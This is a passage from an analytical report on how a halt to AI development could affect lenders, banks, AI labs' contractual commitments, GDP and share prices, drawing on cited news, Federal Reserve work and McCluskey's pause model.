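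In 2008 the losses were larger and fell on institutions that had borrowed far more. In April 2009 the IMF expected banks and other institutions to lose about $4 trillion worldwide, about two-thirds of it at banks. Lehman Brothers had about $30 of assets for each dollar of its own capital and relied on very short-term loans, many of which lenders could refuse to renew the next morning. In the United States, 465 banks failed from 2008 to 2012.

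AI debt looks more like telecoms debt in its size and in who holds it directly. The resemblance is weaker in how much the holders themselves borrow. Many of the private credit funds that hold AI debt borrow from banks, whereas mutual funds in 2001 usually borrowed little.

Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, puts AI investment at 3.6% of American GDP, compared with 1.1% at the peak of the internet and telecoms boom. Debt has not grown in proportion to investment, because until this year hyperscalers paid for most of their building out of profits. If it had, lenders could face much bigger losses than they did in 2001. Each year of heavy borrowing leaves lenders more exposed, so a bust in 2028 could hurt them more than one in 2026.

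### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Worldwide sales of AI debt fell 80%, from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to Morgan Stanley. June was the busiest month of the year, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the decline. September's sales were 56% below the January-to-September average of about $52 billion a month.

For months, investors had been growing less willing to buy AI companies' debt. In July, *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reported that demand for hyperscalers' bonds was plunging just as the companies tried to sell more of them. In September, *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported that buyers of highly rated bonds were cautious about AI companies but bid eagerly for the bonds of banks and industrial firms.

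Still, a lack of willing lenders explains only part of September's drop. Frightened lenders should have turned away weaker borrowers first, but riskier borrowers raised about $14 billion, more than half of the month's total, with SoftBank alone accounting for about $10 billion. No AI company sold an investment-grade bond in the United States that month, although Amazon raised £4.25 billion in sterling. The strongest companies had already borrowed heavily in the first half of the year.

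Morgan Stanley attributed the slowdown partly to that early borrowing. It also cited trouble with permits, power and local politics, and a jump in interest rates that forced some projects to renegotiate their terms. It called the slowdown a pause rather than a retreat. The bank earns fees from selling bonds, so it has some interest in saying this, but its breakdown of the borrowers supports the claim.

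October was worse for the weaker companies. On 16 October Axios published "The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking", and the Financial Times and New York Times ran similar stories the same weekend. Parekh, who summarizes all three, reports that CoreWeave's shares fell almost 25% in a week and that the yield on one of its unsecured bonds rose above 15%. According to the New York Times, bond investors were pricing in a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would miss its obligations. Such figures overstate the risk investors expect, because they include compensation for taking that risk. CoreWeave's chief executive called the moves irrational, and the shares recovered somewhat after Nvidia's Jensen Huang defended the company.

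A company whose bonds yield 15% still pays the original interest on bonds it has already sold. At that yield, a five-year bond paying 9% would trade at about 80 cents on the dollar, and an investor who sold it would take the loss. The company pays the higher rate when it borrows again. At 15%, the $8 billion loan in the earlier example would cost almost $1.6 billion a year, the site's entire rent. Loans secured on a building and its lease are usually cheaper than unsecured bonds, but yields like CoreWeave's would make many new projects not worth building, even with a paying tenant.

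This soon affected several companies. SB Energy, a SoftBank company that had not finished a single data center, needed $174 billion to deliver on its contracts and paused its plan to sell shares to the public. The head of Nebius, a neocloud, said the company had raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion its planned sites would cost. One data center executive told the Financial Times that financing had become "much harder". At least 47 large projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused during 2026, though many had problems with permits or power rather than money.

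The damage did not spread far. In the Fed's data to late October, the extra yield on investment-grade corporate bonds had barely changed since spring, while the extra yield on high-yield bonds had risen slightly. The Fed still described the banking system as sound. *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that companies of all kinds had already sold a record amount of bonds by 27 October. Lenders were distinguishing between risky neoclouds and safe manufacturers, as they should in a healthy credit market.

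AI borrowing also seems to have recovered, at least for stronger companies. Morgan Stanley counted $466 billion of AI debt sales by the end of September, and another market estimate put the total at $599 billion by late November. If the two used similar definitions, companies borrowed about $65 billion a month between those dates, nearly three times as much as in September. SpaceX's $32 billion deal in November also suggests a recovery. Weaker borrowers have had less relief. The Bank of England said in late November that they faced higher refinancing costs, and a few large sales by strong companies can raise the total without helping weaker ones.

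The squeeze is encouraging but incomplete evidence on the argument against a pause. Borrowing fell by four-fifths in three months and weak companies' bonds lost much of their value, but other industries could still borrow. However, labs kept training, customers wanted more computing power, and Google and Meta had strong reasons to honor their guarantees. Most of the companies that stopped borrowing chose to stop and still had money available. A pause could stop weak and strong companies from expanding at the same time, and for years. The autumn of 2026 provides little evidence of how lenders would behave in that situation.

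### How manageable losses could still spread

Suppose ten private credit funds have each borrowed $1 billion from banks, and one has made ruinous loans to data centers. If the banks know which one, they stop lending to it. If they don't, the cautious choice is to lend less to all ten, which leaves the nine sound funds with less to lend to dentists and manufacturers.

AI finance is opaque enough to make this realistic. EconoTimes reports that the Fed's count of new AI debt leaves out the most private kind of placement. A bank studying Broadcom's or Google's debts might also miss what the company could owe under its guarantees.

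Forced sales could spread the losses further. By late September, investment-grade bonds had lost investors 3% since the start of the year, and Morgan Stanley thought that was enough to trigger large withdrawals from bond funds. Rising interest rates, not AI defaults, had caused the loss. A bond fund facing withdrawals sells whatever it can, which may include bonds issued by supermarkets or banks. If a pause came when funds were already facing large withdrawals, bond prices could fall much further than the pause alone would justify.

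Many private credit funds can limit withdrawals. 樊 reports that funds were still doing so, that more money was leaving than arriving, and that the share prices of business development companies had fallen. These limits protect a fund from having to sell good loans cheaply. But an investor who needs cash and can't get it from one fund may take it from another, and news that one fund has restricted withdrawals can start a run on another.

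Banks might also have to lend more when they would rather cut back. When a fund draws on its credit line, the bank must hold more capital against the loan. In the IMF's 2025 test, about 10% of American banks and 30% of European ones would lose a significant amount of capital if nonbanks became riskier and drew their credit lines in full. GlobalCapital's *Non-bank lenders raise ‘spectre’ of risk to stability, warns IMF* reports that several American and euro-area banks have lent or promised nonbanks more than they hold in core capital.

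Banks' credit lines to private credit funds are small relative to the banking system. Estimates run from $220 billion to $500 billion, so even if funds drew every dollar and banks lost a tenth of it, banks would lose between $22 billion and $50 billion. The bigger problem would be the other lending that banks gave up to make room for these loans. The banks most exposed to nonbanks could also be among the weak ones in the IMF's 22%, since those weak banks' links to nonbanks are deepening.

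Finally, governments have less money for a rescue than in 2008. US government debt held by the public was about 35% of GDP before that crisis and is now about 100%. The Bank of England reports that government bond yields in several rich countries are near their highest in two decades, and Vamvakidis and Wu warn that policymakers have "much less room" to support the economy after a shock. Inflation is also rising, which makes it harder for central banks to cut interest rates.

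Central banks create the money they lend, so they could still lend to sound banks that had run short of cash. That would help with forced sales and drawn credit lines, which are mainly cash problems. It would do much less for a lender whose data-center loans had gone bad, because another loan does not replace lost capital.

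## Do the AI labs themselves owe enough to set off a crisis?

The independent frontier labs seem to have borrowed fairly little in their own names. Anthropic, which published detailed accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026, has far more cash than debt, and its shareholders would bear much of the loss if it failed. But other companies have borrowed tens of billions of dollars to build what Anthropic has promised to rent, and their lenders could lose money if Anthropic stopped paying.

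### A failed lab and a failed bank

Shareholders have supplied most of the labs' money, and the labs never have to repay them. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. Its public share sale in November raised about $81 billion more (Faisal, *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale*, 2026). Some of that went to existing shareholders, who were also selling shares (Anthropic's prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed 2 November 2026).

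Some of the earlier money came as convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Mowshowitz considers these already converted in effect, and Cape Fear Advisors reports that Amazon's $8 billion of notes were turning into preferred shares. Anthropic's ordinary borrowing is much smaller. It owes Amazon the $6.2 billion of older loans described earlier, and it has a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity and expires 30 months after the listing. Its cash in October would have repaid the older loans about 21 times.

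A bank can collapse in days because its depositors can all demand their money at once, while its loans take years to be repaid. Banks also process other people's wages and bills. Anthropic takes no deposits and runs no payment system, and a shareholder who wants to leave has to find a buyer. Cape Fear Advisors describes a closed-end fund that had put about 18% of its assets into Anthropic. If Anthropic became worthless, the fund's investors would lose nearly a fifth of their money, but the loss would not force the fund to sell its other assets, because closed-end funds don't pay out investors who want to leave.

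A bankrupt lab could also keep selling access to its models while a court sorted out its debts. Customers might face higher prices or worse service, but that would not stop them from borrowing or paying their staff.

### What Anthropic lost in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing deals and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

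The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but it is a very poor measure of whether Anthropic can pay its bills. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $21.9 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 million and can take repayment in shares. If those shares rise in value to $5 million, the company records a $4 million loss without paying out any cash. Anthropic's net loss grew because investors thought the company was worth more, and a fall in its valuation while the notes were outstanding would have produced a gain.

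### Why $895 billion of promises is not $895 billion of debt

Anthropic's commitments of $895.4 billion are about 13 times its annualized revenue, which was roughly $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic owes most of this money only as suppliers deliver computing power that it can use or sell. The ratio is therefore not comparable to a bank's leverage, which measures borrowed money.

The ratio also compares one year of revenue with about 19 years of bills. EconoTimes reports that about $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Spread evenly, the total would be about $47 billion a year, less than Anthropic already takes in.

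The labs can also get out of some of their commitments easily. As of May, Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deal has since grown to as much as $120.5 billion, but once Anthropic gains the right to leave on 90 days' notice, it will be bound to pay only about $9 billion of that, or 8%.

Anthropic's payments due soonest are the hardest to cancel. Only about $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027 comes under contracts with termination rights or unmet conditions, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under deals with no fixed price, which would take the total past $1 trillion.

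A more useful test is whether Anthropic could make its scheduled payments each year if its revenue stopped growing. Those payments rise to roughly $116 billion a year after September 2027. Two more quarters of growth at the third quarter's 47% would lift annualized revenue well above that, but a pause might prevent that growth.

The table shows roughly how long Anthropic's cash would last if a pause had begun in October 2026. It assumes that Anthropic gets no new money from Amazon or Google and spends $18 billion a year on wages and all other costs except computing, which is about what the third-quarter accounts imply. The last column includes the whole $81 billion from the share sale, which is a generous assumption.

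| Revenue during the pause | Shortfall in the first year | Shortfall in each later year | $131 billion lasts until | $212 billion lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $68 billion a year | $20 billion | $66 billion | Mid-2029 | Summer 2030 |
| Falls by half | $54 billion | $100 billion | Mid-2028 | Spring 2029 |

So Anthropic could probably get through a two-year pause, even if it lost many customers. The estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that Anthropic would keep contracts it could cancel and that suppliers would deliver everything on time. But a lender whose loan depends on ten years of rent needs Anthropic to last much longer than two years, and on these figures it could only do that by growing or by getting out of its contracts.

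### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the November amendment, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models. According to Rijo, the threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and reaching it would trigger extra safety rules. If those rules delayed a model, Anthropic could lose revenue while its minimum payments continued.

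Mowshowitz reads the October version to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. He also describes AI that improves itself as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. This supports the claim that repayment depends on progress, at least as Anthropic sees its own prospects.

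The prospectus describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. That gives the directors some legal room to give up profits for safety, but it doesn't release the company from its contracts. A lab that used this freedom would still have to pay its suppliers and landlords.

Investors have already tolerated one small delay. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's October filing disclosed a setback of more than a month in training a new model, and the record share sale went ahead within four weeks. This is a very weak test of how investors would react to a pause, since the delay affected only one lab and nobody expected it to be permanent.

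### OpenAI's larger promises

OpenAI has made more than $1 trillion of deals with AI companies and chipmakers, according to Myers West's *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* to the US Senate's banking committee. Myers West co-directs the AI Now Institute and is a critic of the industry. Her testimony lists deals of $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave. The $1 trillion total is out of date because it comes from an October 2025 count, made before OpenAI announced the Microsoft and Amazon contracts. It also includes looser partnerships, such as a plan for Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI as it builds data centers.

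Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026. A trillion dollars is 40 times that, and the four contracts alone are 24 times. Both ratios are much higher than Anthropic's 13, partly because Anthropic's revenue figure is seven months newer. OpenAI has since fallen behind its own revenue target, and was running 20% short for the fourth quarter, the Wall Street Journal reported in December.

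OpenAI's borrowing is harder to establish. The company announced a $4 billion credit line from nine banks in October 2024 and may have borrowed more since. Even if it owed $40 billion, that would be only about 4% of the roughly $1 trillion that large American banks have at stake in companies that help finance AI.

The Oracle contract is more worrying than anything OpenAI is known to owe a bank. Oracle has $260 billion of leases that haven't started yet, and it probably needs much of that space for OpenAI. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would still owe its lenders and landlords. Myers West says OpenAI's suppliers have made similar deals with each other, so a missed payment could leave several of them short of money. She adds that more investors are buying credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, to protect against losses on AI.

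### The lease in Kentucky

A purchase commitment starts to work like debt when the supplier borrows against it. In July 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent three data center buildings in Hawesville, Kentucky, from TeraWulf, which is also building the Lake Mariner site. The 20-year lease should bring TeraWulf about $19 billion, or an average of $950 million a year. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that TeraWulf's revenue in its latest quarter was $34 million. At that rate, the average annual rent would be about seven times TeraWulf's annual revenue.

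Few lenders would give such a small company billions of dollars based on its existing business. When TeraWulf announced the lease, it said it expected an investment-grade company to support it, and in November Google agreed to back Anthropic's rent. Faisal reports that TeraWulf now plans to sell about $5 billion of high-yield bonds and put in about $1 billion of its own money.

Anthropic has not borrowed any of that $5 billion, but the bondholders lent the money because Anthropic promised to pay rent, and they expect that rent to repay them.

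If Anthropic went bankrupt, the bondholders could not count on collecting the full $19 billion. American bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt tenant abandon a lease and limits the landlord's claim for future rent to at most three years' worth. In Kentucky that would be about $2.9 billion, well short of the $5 billion that TeraWulf plans to borrow, and the tenant might pay only part of it. The bondholders would have to recover the rest from a new tenant, a sale of the buildings or Google. Google's guarantee is especially valuable because the limit generally doesn't apply to a solvent company that has guaranteed the rent.

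But as at Lake Mariner, that promise doesn't cover construction. Faisal writes that it takes effect only once the last data hall is running, which should be in 2028. It ends after Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months. TeraWulf expects this to happen in 2028 too, although Blackstone has told investors that the rating may not come soon after the listing. If a pause began before Anthropic earned the rating, Google would probably have to keep backing the rent for years. A pause in 2030 might come after Google's obligation had ended, leaving the bondholders to depend on Anthropic alone for most of the lease.

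Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, found that the agreement also bars Google from abandoning a lease during the first six years of coverage as long as its own chips in the building can draw at least half the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment. Google's commitment therefore seems firmest once the building is full of Google chips. Brinsa argues that such guarantees begin to look like ownership when AI revenue arrives late. In a pause, Google might end up using buildings that Anthropic no longer wanted, which would help the bondholders and leave Google with more computing power than its rival.

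Lenders value this kind of support. In October 2025 they placed more than $10 billion of orders for the $3.2 billion of Lake Mariner debt, according to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). Rating agencies still graded that debt as junk, at the safer end of the range. Shareholders responded less favorably to the Kentucky guarantee. Moadel (2026) reports in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* that on the day of the news, TeraWulf's shares fell 4% and those of Cipher Digital, which is building another of Anthropic's sites, fell 18%. Moadel thinks investors were nervous about who would pay before the first tenant moved in.

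### Labs inside rich companies

Google DeepMind doesn't have to persuade a small developer's lenders that it will pay its rent, because it belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising and can borrow against all its businesses. In June 2026 Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). If DeepMind stopped training new models, Google could use the chips for search, rent them to cloud customers or leave some idle, and still have the income to repay its lenders.

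An industry-wide pause would cost Google more than that, because it would also have to honor its guarantees for Anthropic's sites. But Google can absorb those losses far more easily than TeraWulf could. Not every large parent is as strong. SpaceX also owns a frontier lab, but it apparently relies on Anthropic for about a third of its revenue.

The same distinction applies to Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic owes at least $276 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, all of which could repay their own lenders without its money. The bigger worry is borrowers that could not. Epoch AI traces nearly $50 billion of debt to Anthropic's chips and the five data centers that developers are building for it. The Kentucky bonds would bring that to about $55 billion, nearly nine times what Anthropic owes Amazon in older loans, and seven separately financed projects would then depend on one tenant. Schmedders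 points out that a large customer can hurt several such investments at once by cutting its spending plans, without missing a payment.

The danger from the labs therefore comes mainly from debts that others have taken on because of the labs' promises. Anthropic's share of those debts is $55 billion, much of it backed by Google or Broadcom. That is too small to cause a banking crisis by itself, but it could grow quickly. The $34.5 billion chip loan pays for slightly more than one gigawatt of computing, and Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe it as the first of a series that could finance over 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs by 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, that would mean nearly $700 billion of debt, almost none of which would appear as borrowing in the labs' own accounts.

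## What would a halt do to share prices and economic growth?

A halt could also hurt people with no connection to AI lending, by slowing the economy and shrinking their savings. The best-known estimate, which David Sacks cited to argue against stopping AI, is that the industry supplied 75% of American growth in the first quarter of 2026. That estimate uses real data but ignores imports, and economists who subtract them get about half that share. Falling share prices would probably do more damage than lost orders for chips and buildings.

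### Where the 75% comes from

In the first official estimate, the American economy grew at an annual rate of 2.0% in the first quarter. Bove shows that business investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of that growth, or 76%.

Consumer spending contributed another 1.08 points, or 54% by the same method. The two shares total 130% because other components, including imports, reduced growth, so such percentages are easy to misread. The three investment categories are also much broader than AI, covering things like a law firm's laptops and a drug company's laboratory research.

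Imports matter because GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding up spending and then removing whatever came from abroad:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a hyperscaler pays $100 for a server, of which $90 goes to a factory in Taiwan and $10 to the Americans who install it. Investment rises by $100, which is the amount counted in the 75% claim, but imports rise by $90, so American GDP rises by $10. If the hyperscaler cancels the order, American GDP is $10 lower, and most of the lost income is Taiwan's.

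*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three Federal Reserve economists, adds up the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the result as about 0.73 percentage points in the first quarter, when the economy grew 2.1% by the revised official estimate. Net imports of computers and their parts alone subtracted 0.45 points. Without that subtraction, AI's share of growth would have been about 56%, so about half of the drop from 76% to 35% comes from choosing narrower categories and half from counting imports.

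The economist Menzie Chinn reached a similar answer in *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth*, a post on the economics blog Econbrowser. Chinn used an estimate of 1.6% for the quarter's growth.

| Estimate for the first quarter of 2026 | AI's contribution (points) | Total growth | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks's claim, imports ignored | 1.52 | 2.0% | 76% |
| Soto and colleagues, net of imports | 0.73 | 2.1% | 35% |
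| Econbrowser, net of imports | 0.63 | 1.6% | 39% |

Both adjusted figures are approximate. Soto and colleagues acknowledge making strong assumptions about which categories to include and how much of each was imported. But a third or more of growth is a large share for one industry, and Chinn also calls the contribution considerable.

The latest data are less favorable to the claim. Growth reached 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, according to official figures in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the revision to consumer spending and to stronger investment in software and the AI buildout. The first estimate already showed investment in computers and related equipment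 growing at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026).

However, AI-related imports were also higher than first thought. In *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026), Chinn finds that computer and software investment added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. By that measure, AI's net contribution was close to zero in the year's fastest-growing quarter. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, because the measure leaves out data center construction, which is mostly American work.

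### What growth would have been without the boom

Subtracting imports corrects the arithmetic, but it still doesn't show how much the economy would have grown without AI, because some of the money, workers and electricity would have gone to other uses. The same problem affects a larger estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman. He calculated that information-processing equipment and software, which made up 4% of the economy, accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. Furman told Fortune (2025) that growth would probably not have vanished without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other sectors would have grown more.

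There are signs of this crowding out. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Cost-adjusted spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13% over the past year. AI did not cause all of these declines. A halt would still free some builders and credit for factories and homes, but probably not within a few months.

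Furman estimated the whole effect with FRB/US, the model Federal Reserve staff use to forecast the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. He put this extra spending into the model, assumed that 75% of it went on imports, and let the Fed raise interest rates in response to higher demand and inflation. In the simulation, the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Adding the boom in AI shares, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, doubled the effect to about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

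These are effects on the size of the economy, built up over about two years, so they are not directly comparable with a share of one quarter's growth. The model's estimate for a reversal of the boom gives a better idea of what a halt might do. If the buildout ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession", but warns that the estimate comes from only one model.

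The model's main weakness for estimating the effects of a halt is that it treats the end of a boom as nearly the reverse of the boom. A fall can cause damage that has no counterpart in a rise. For example, developers could go bankrupt if AI shares fell and tenants stopped renting. The simulation gives a reasonable estimate of the damage if lenders stay calm, but whether they would is the point in dispute.

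The simulation also leaves out productivity gains from using AI. This matters little so far, because *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, another Federal Reserve paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI's effect on overall productivity still appears small. A training pause would mean losing later productivity gains from the models that labs did not train, and that loss could eventually be far larger than the immediate loss of spending.

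A later halt would also take more away from GDP. If data center spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP each year, in Furman's model the buildout contributes about 0.7% of GDP by the end of 2028, more than twice the current figure, not counting any effect from share prices.

### Chips, buildings and jobs

In Furman's simulation, about 90% of spending on computers goes abroad, compared with only about 10% of spending on construction. Canceling $1 billion of servers would therefore reduce American GDP by about $100 million, while canceling $1 billion of construction would reduce it by about $900 million. A training pause would mainly reduce demand for new chips at first, while a ban on new data centers would also stop construction. For each dollar of canceled spending, the ban would do more harm to American growth than the training pause, and less to Taiwan and South Korea.

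Total spending on data centers and their equipment is now about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. If a pause halved it within a year, spending would fall by $420 billion. At Furman's average import share, $315 billion of that would fall on foreign suppliers and $105 billion on American ones, so the direct loss would be about 0.3% of GDP. Laid-off workers and affected suppliers would then spend less, adding to the loss, while lower interest rates would offset part of it.

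A halt would affect construction workers first. Bove cites a count by the American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, of nearly 2,800 American data centers either announced or under construction. The group expected them to generate 4.7 million temporary jobs and nearly 700,000 permanent ones. These totals may be too high, because an advocacy group has reasons to count generously and developers will never build some of the announced sites. Even if they are, most of the jobs would end when the buildings were finished, so a halt would bring forward many losses that were coming anyway.

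### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

Share prices could fall much further than GDP, because they depend on profits that investors expect decades from now. In May 2026, Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published a model of how a pause would affect share prices. He wanted to protect his own investments and predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. His model is unusual because it starts with a deliberate halt, whereas central banks and most economists have studied what would happen if AI fell short of expectations.

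In the scenario, governments become alarmed by job losses and serious accidents in late 2027. From the start of 2028, an international agency restricts every data center above a power threshold, set at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. The restrictions last two years and slow AI progress to a fifth of its normal speed. Labs cut their spending on training by 90%, and some of the idle computing power goes to inference at lower prices. Because the rules are imperfect, they also slow other high-performance computing by 15%. Investors expect development to resume in 2030, but under regulation that holds progress to about half its unrestricted rate.

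The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, falls 27.8% at once. A year later it is still down 17.6%.

| Group of companies | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 44% | 34% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
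| Companies outside AI | $35 trillion | 12% | 1% |
| **All** | **$72 trillion** | **28%** | **18%** |

Companies outside AI lose $4.2 trillion at first and regain nearly all of it within a year, which accounts for more than half of the market's rebound. McCluskey expects investors to overreact briefly, partly because some will have to sell shares to repay loans. He also expects interest rates in 2029 to be about 7% with a pause, instead of 11% without one. A $100 profit due in ten years is worth about $35 today at 11% and about $51 at 7%. Lower rates would therefore help a supermarket chain's shares even as its customers spent less.

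Those interest rates reflect how much investors in the model expect from AI. Without a pause, the model has economic growth rising gradually to 30% a year by 2040, when the fastest-growing part of the AI industry takes in $200 trillion, up from $350 billion in 2025. McCluskey presents this growth path mostly as what investors will believe in 2028, after AI has surprised them, rather than as a personal forecast. If investors in 2028 expect more ordinary growth, a pause would cause a smaller fall in AI share prices.

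### Which assumptions matter

McCluskey varied the assumptions one at a time and recorded the immediate fall in the S&P 500.

| Assumption | Range tested | Fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | Low to high | 22.5% to 31.8% |
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new training | Low to high | 22.2% to 31.2% |
| Growth in available computing power without a pause | 40% to 80% a year | 24.1% to 30.8% |
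| Speed of progress allowed after the pause | 75% to 30% of the unregulated rate | 24.5% to 30.3% |
| Length of the pause | One to four years | 27.5% to 29.6% |
| How many easy gains remain for AI | Few to many | 27.1% to 28.4% |

The second row is relevant to the claim that borrowers need AI models to keep improving. Even if most of AI's near-term value comes from existing models, the index falls by 22%. The fall is 18.9% when McCluskey also assumes that AI is less central to growth, and 35.9% with high values for both assumptions.

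The length of the pause makes little difference to share prices. Doubling it from two years to four deepens the fall by less than two points, because most of the fall comes from the slower progress that investors expect afterwards. If a two-year pause only delayed progress, the industry's projected 2038 revenue of $101 trillion would arrive in 2040. In the model, 2040 revenue is $26 trillion because regulation continues to hold AI back throughout the 2030s. On this reasoning, people designing a pause could limit the fall in share prices more by saying what would be allowed afterwards than by shortening the pause.

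Lenders would care more about how long the halt lasted, because loans fall due on fixed dates. The model can't capture this because it has no banks, and debt appears only in the brief overreaction, when investors who borrowed to buy shares have to sell them. It leaves out data center defaults and cuts in lending by banks or funds. The 27.8% is therefore an estimate of how far shares would fall if the financial system kept working, and the model can't be used to test whether it would.

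The model's estimate that the AI sector would lose about $840 trillion in market value is plainly wrong, because all the companies in the model are worth only $72 trillion, and the AI companies among them $37 trillion. The estimate is 7.5 times the $112 trillion that the model gives as the present value of AI companies' forgone revenue. The program probably multiplies that revenue by a price-to-sales ratio. This ratio converts one year's sales into a company's value and already accounts for sales in later years, so applying it to many years' total revenue counts future sales twice.

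The falls in the table can't come directly from the $840 trillion, since no company can lose more than its whole value. But an error that large in the model's summary is a good reason not to trust its decimal places. The sensitivity table also understates the uncertainty, because every run keeps the same extraordinary growth path. The ranking of the losses seems more reliable than their size, since it makes sense that labs and chipmakers would lose most and companies outside AI least.

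A fall of 28% would be severe but not unprecedented. The S&P 500 fell by about 25% between January and October 2022, and the United States avoided both a recession and a banking crisis that year. But investors had nine months to adjust to that decline, whereas the fall McCluskey describes is immediate.

### From lost wealth to lost spending

Josh Bivens's rule, described earlier, that each dollar of lost share wealth cuts spending by about two cents can be used to estimate how these falls would affect the economy. His example of a $10 trillion loss comes from the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* Share prices were about 40 times company earnings, and Bivens supposed that the ratio fell to 30, slightly above its long-run average. That would take a quarter off the roughly $40 trillion of shares that American households own.

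In McCluskey's scenario, a pause destroys $20 trillion of market value. Doubling Bivens's estimate of a $200 billion cut in spending gives $400 billion, or 1.3% of GDP.

But the doubling assumes that American households own every share that falls. Bivens's 25% fall is close to McCluskey's 28%. Their dollar figures differ mostly because Bivens counts only the shares American households own, while McCluskey counts the companies' entire value, including what foreigners own. A 27.8% loss on households' $40 trillion is about $11 trillion, which would cut spending by about 0.7% of GDP. Households may own considerably more by 2028, so the cut is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%.

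The two-cent figure is also uncertain. Bigot and Espic's *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (2026), a Banque de France note, estimates about 2.7 cents per dollar, according to Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). The note also warns that high share prices leave American households exposed to a correction.

| Loss in share values | Spending lost per dollar | Spending lost | Share of GDP |
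|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion, Bivens's example | 2 cents | $200 billion | 0.65% |
| $11 trillion, McCluskey's fall applied to households' $40 trillion | 2 cents | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| $12.7 trillion, McCluskey's loss after one year | 2 cents | $250 billion | 0.8% |
| $20 trillion, McCluskey's immediate loss | 2 cents | $400 billion | 1.3% |
| $20 trillion, McCluskey's immediate loss | 2.7 cents | $540 billion | 1.8% |

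The third row may be the most useful, because households don't adjust their spending immediately after a crash, and if prices recover as McCluskey expects, many will never make the full cut. Including the direct loss of investment, a pause might reduce American demand by 1% to 2% of GDP. An economy growing at 4.3% would slow sharply but keep growing, while one growing at 1.6% might shrink.

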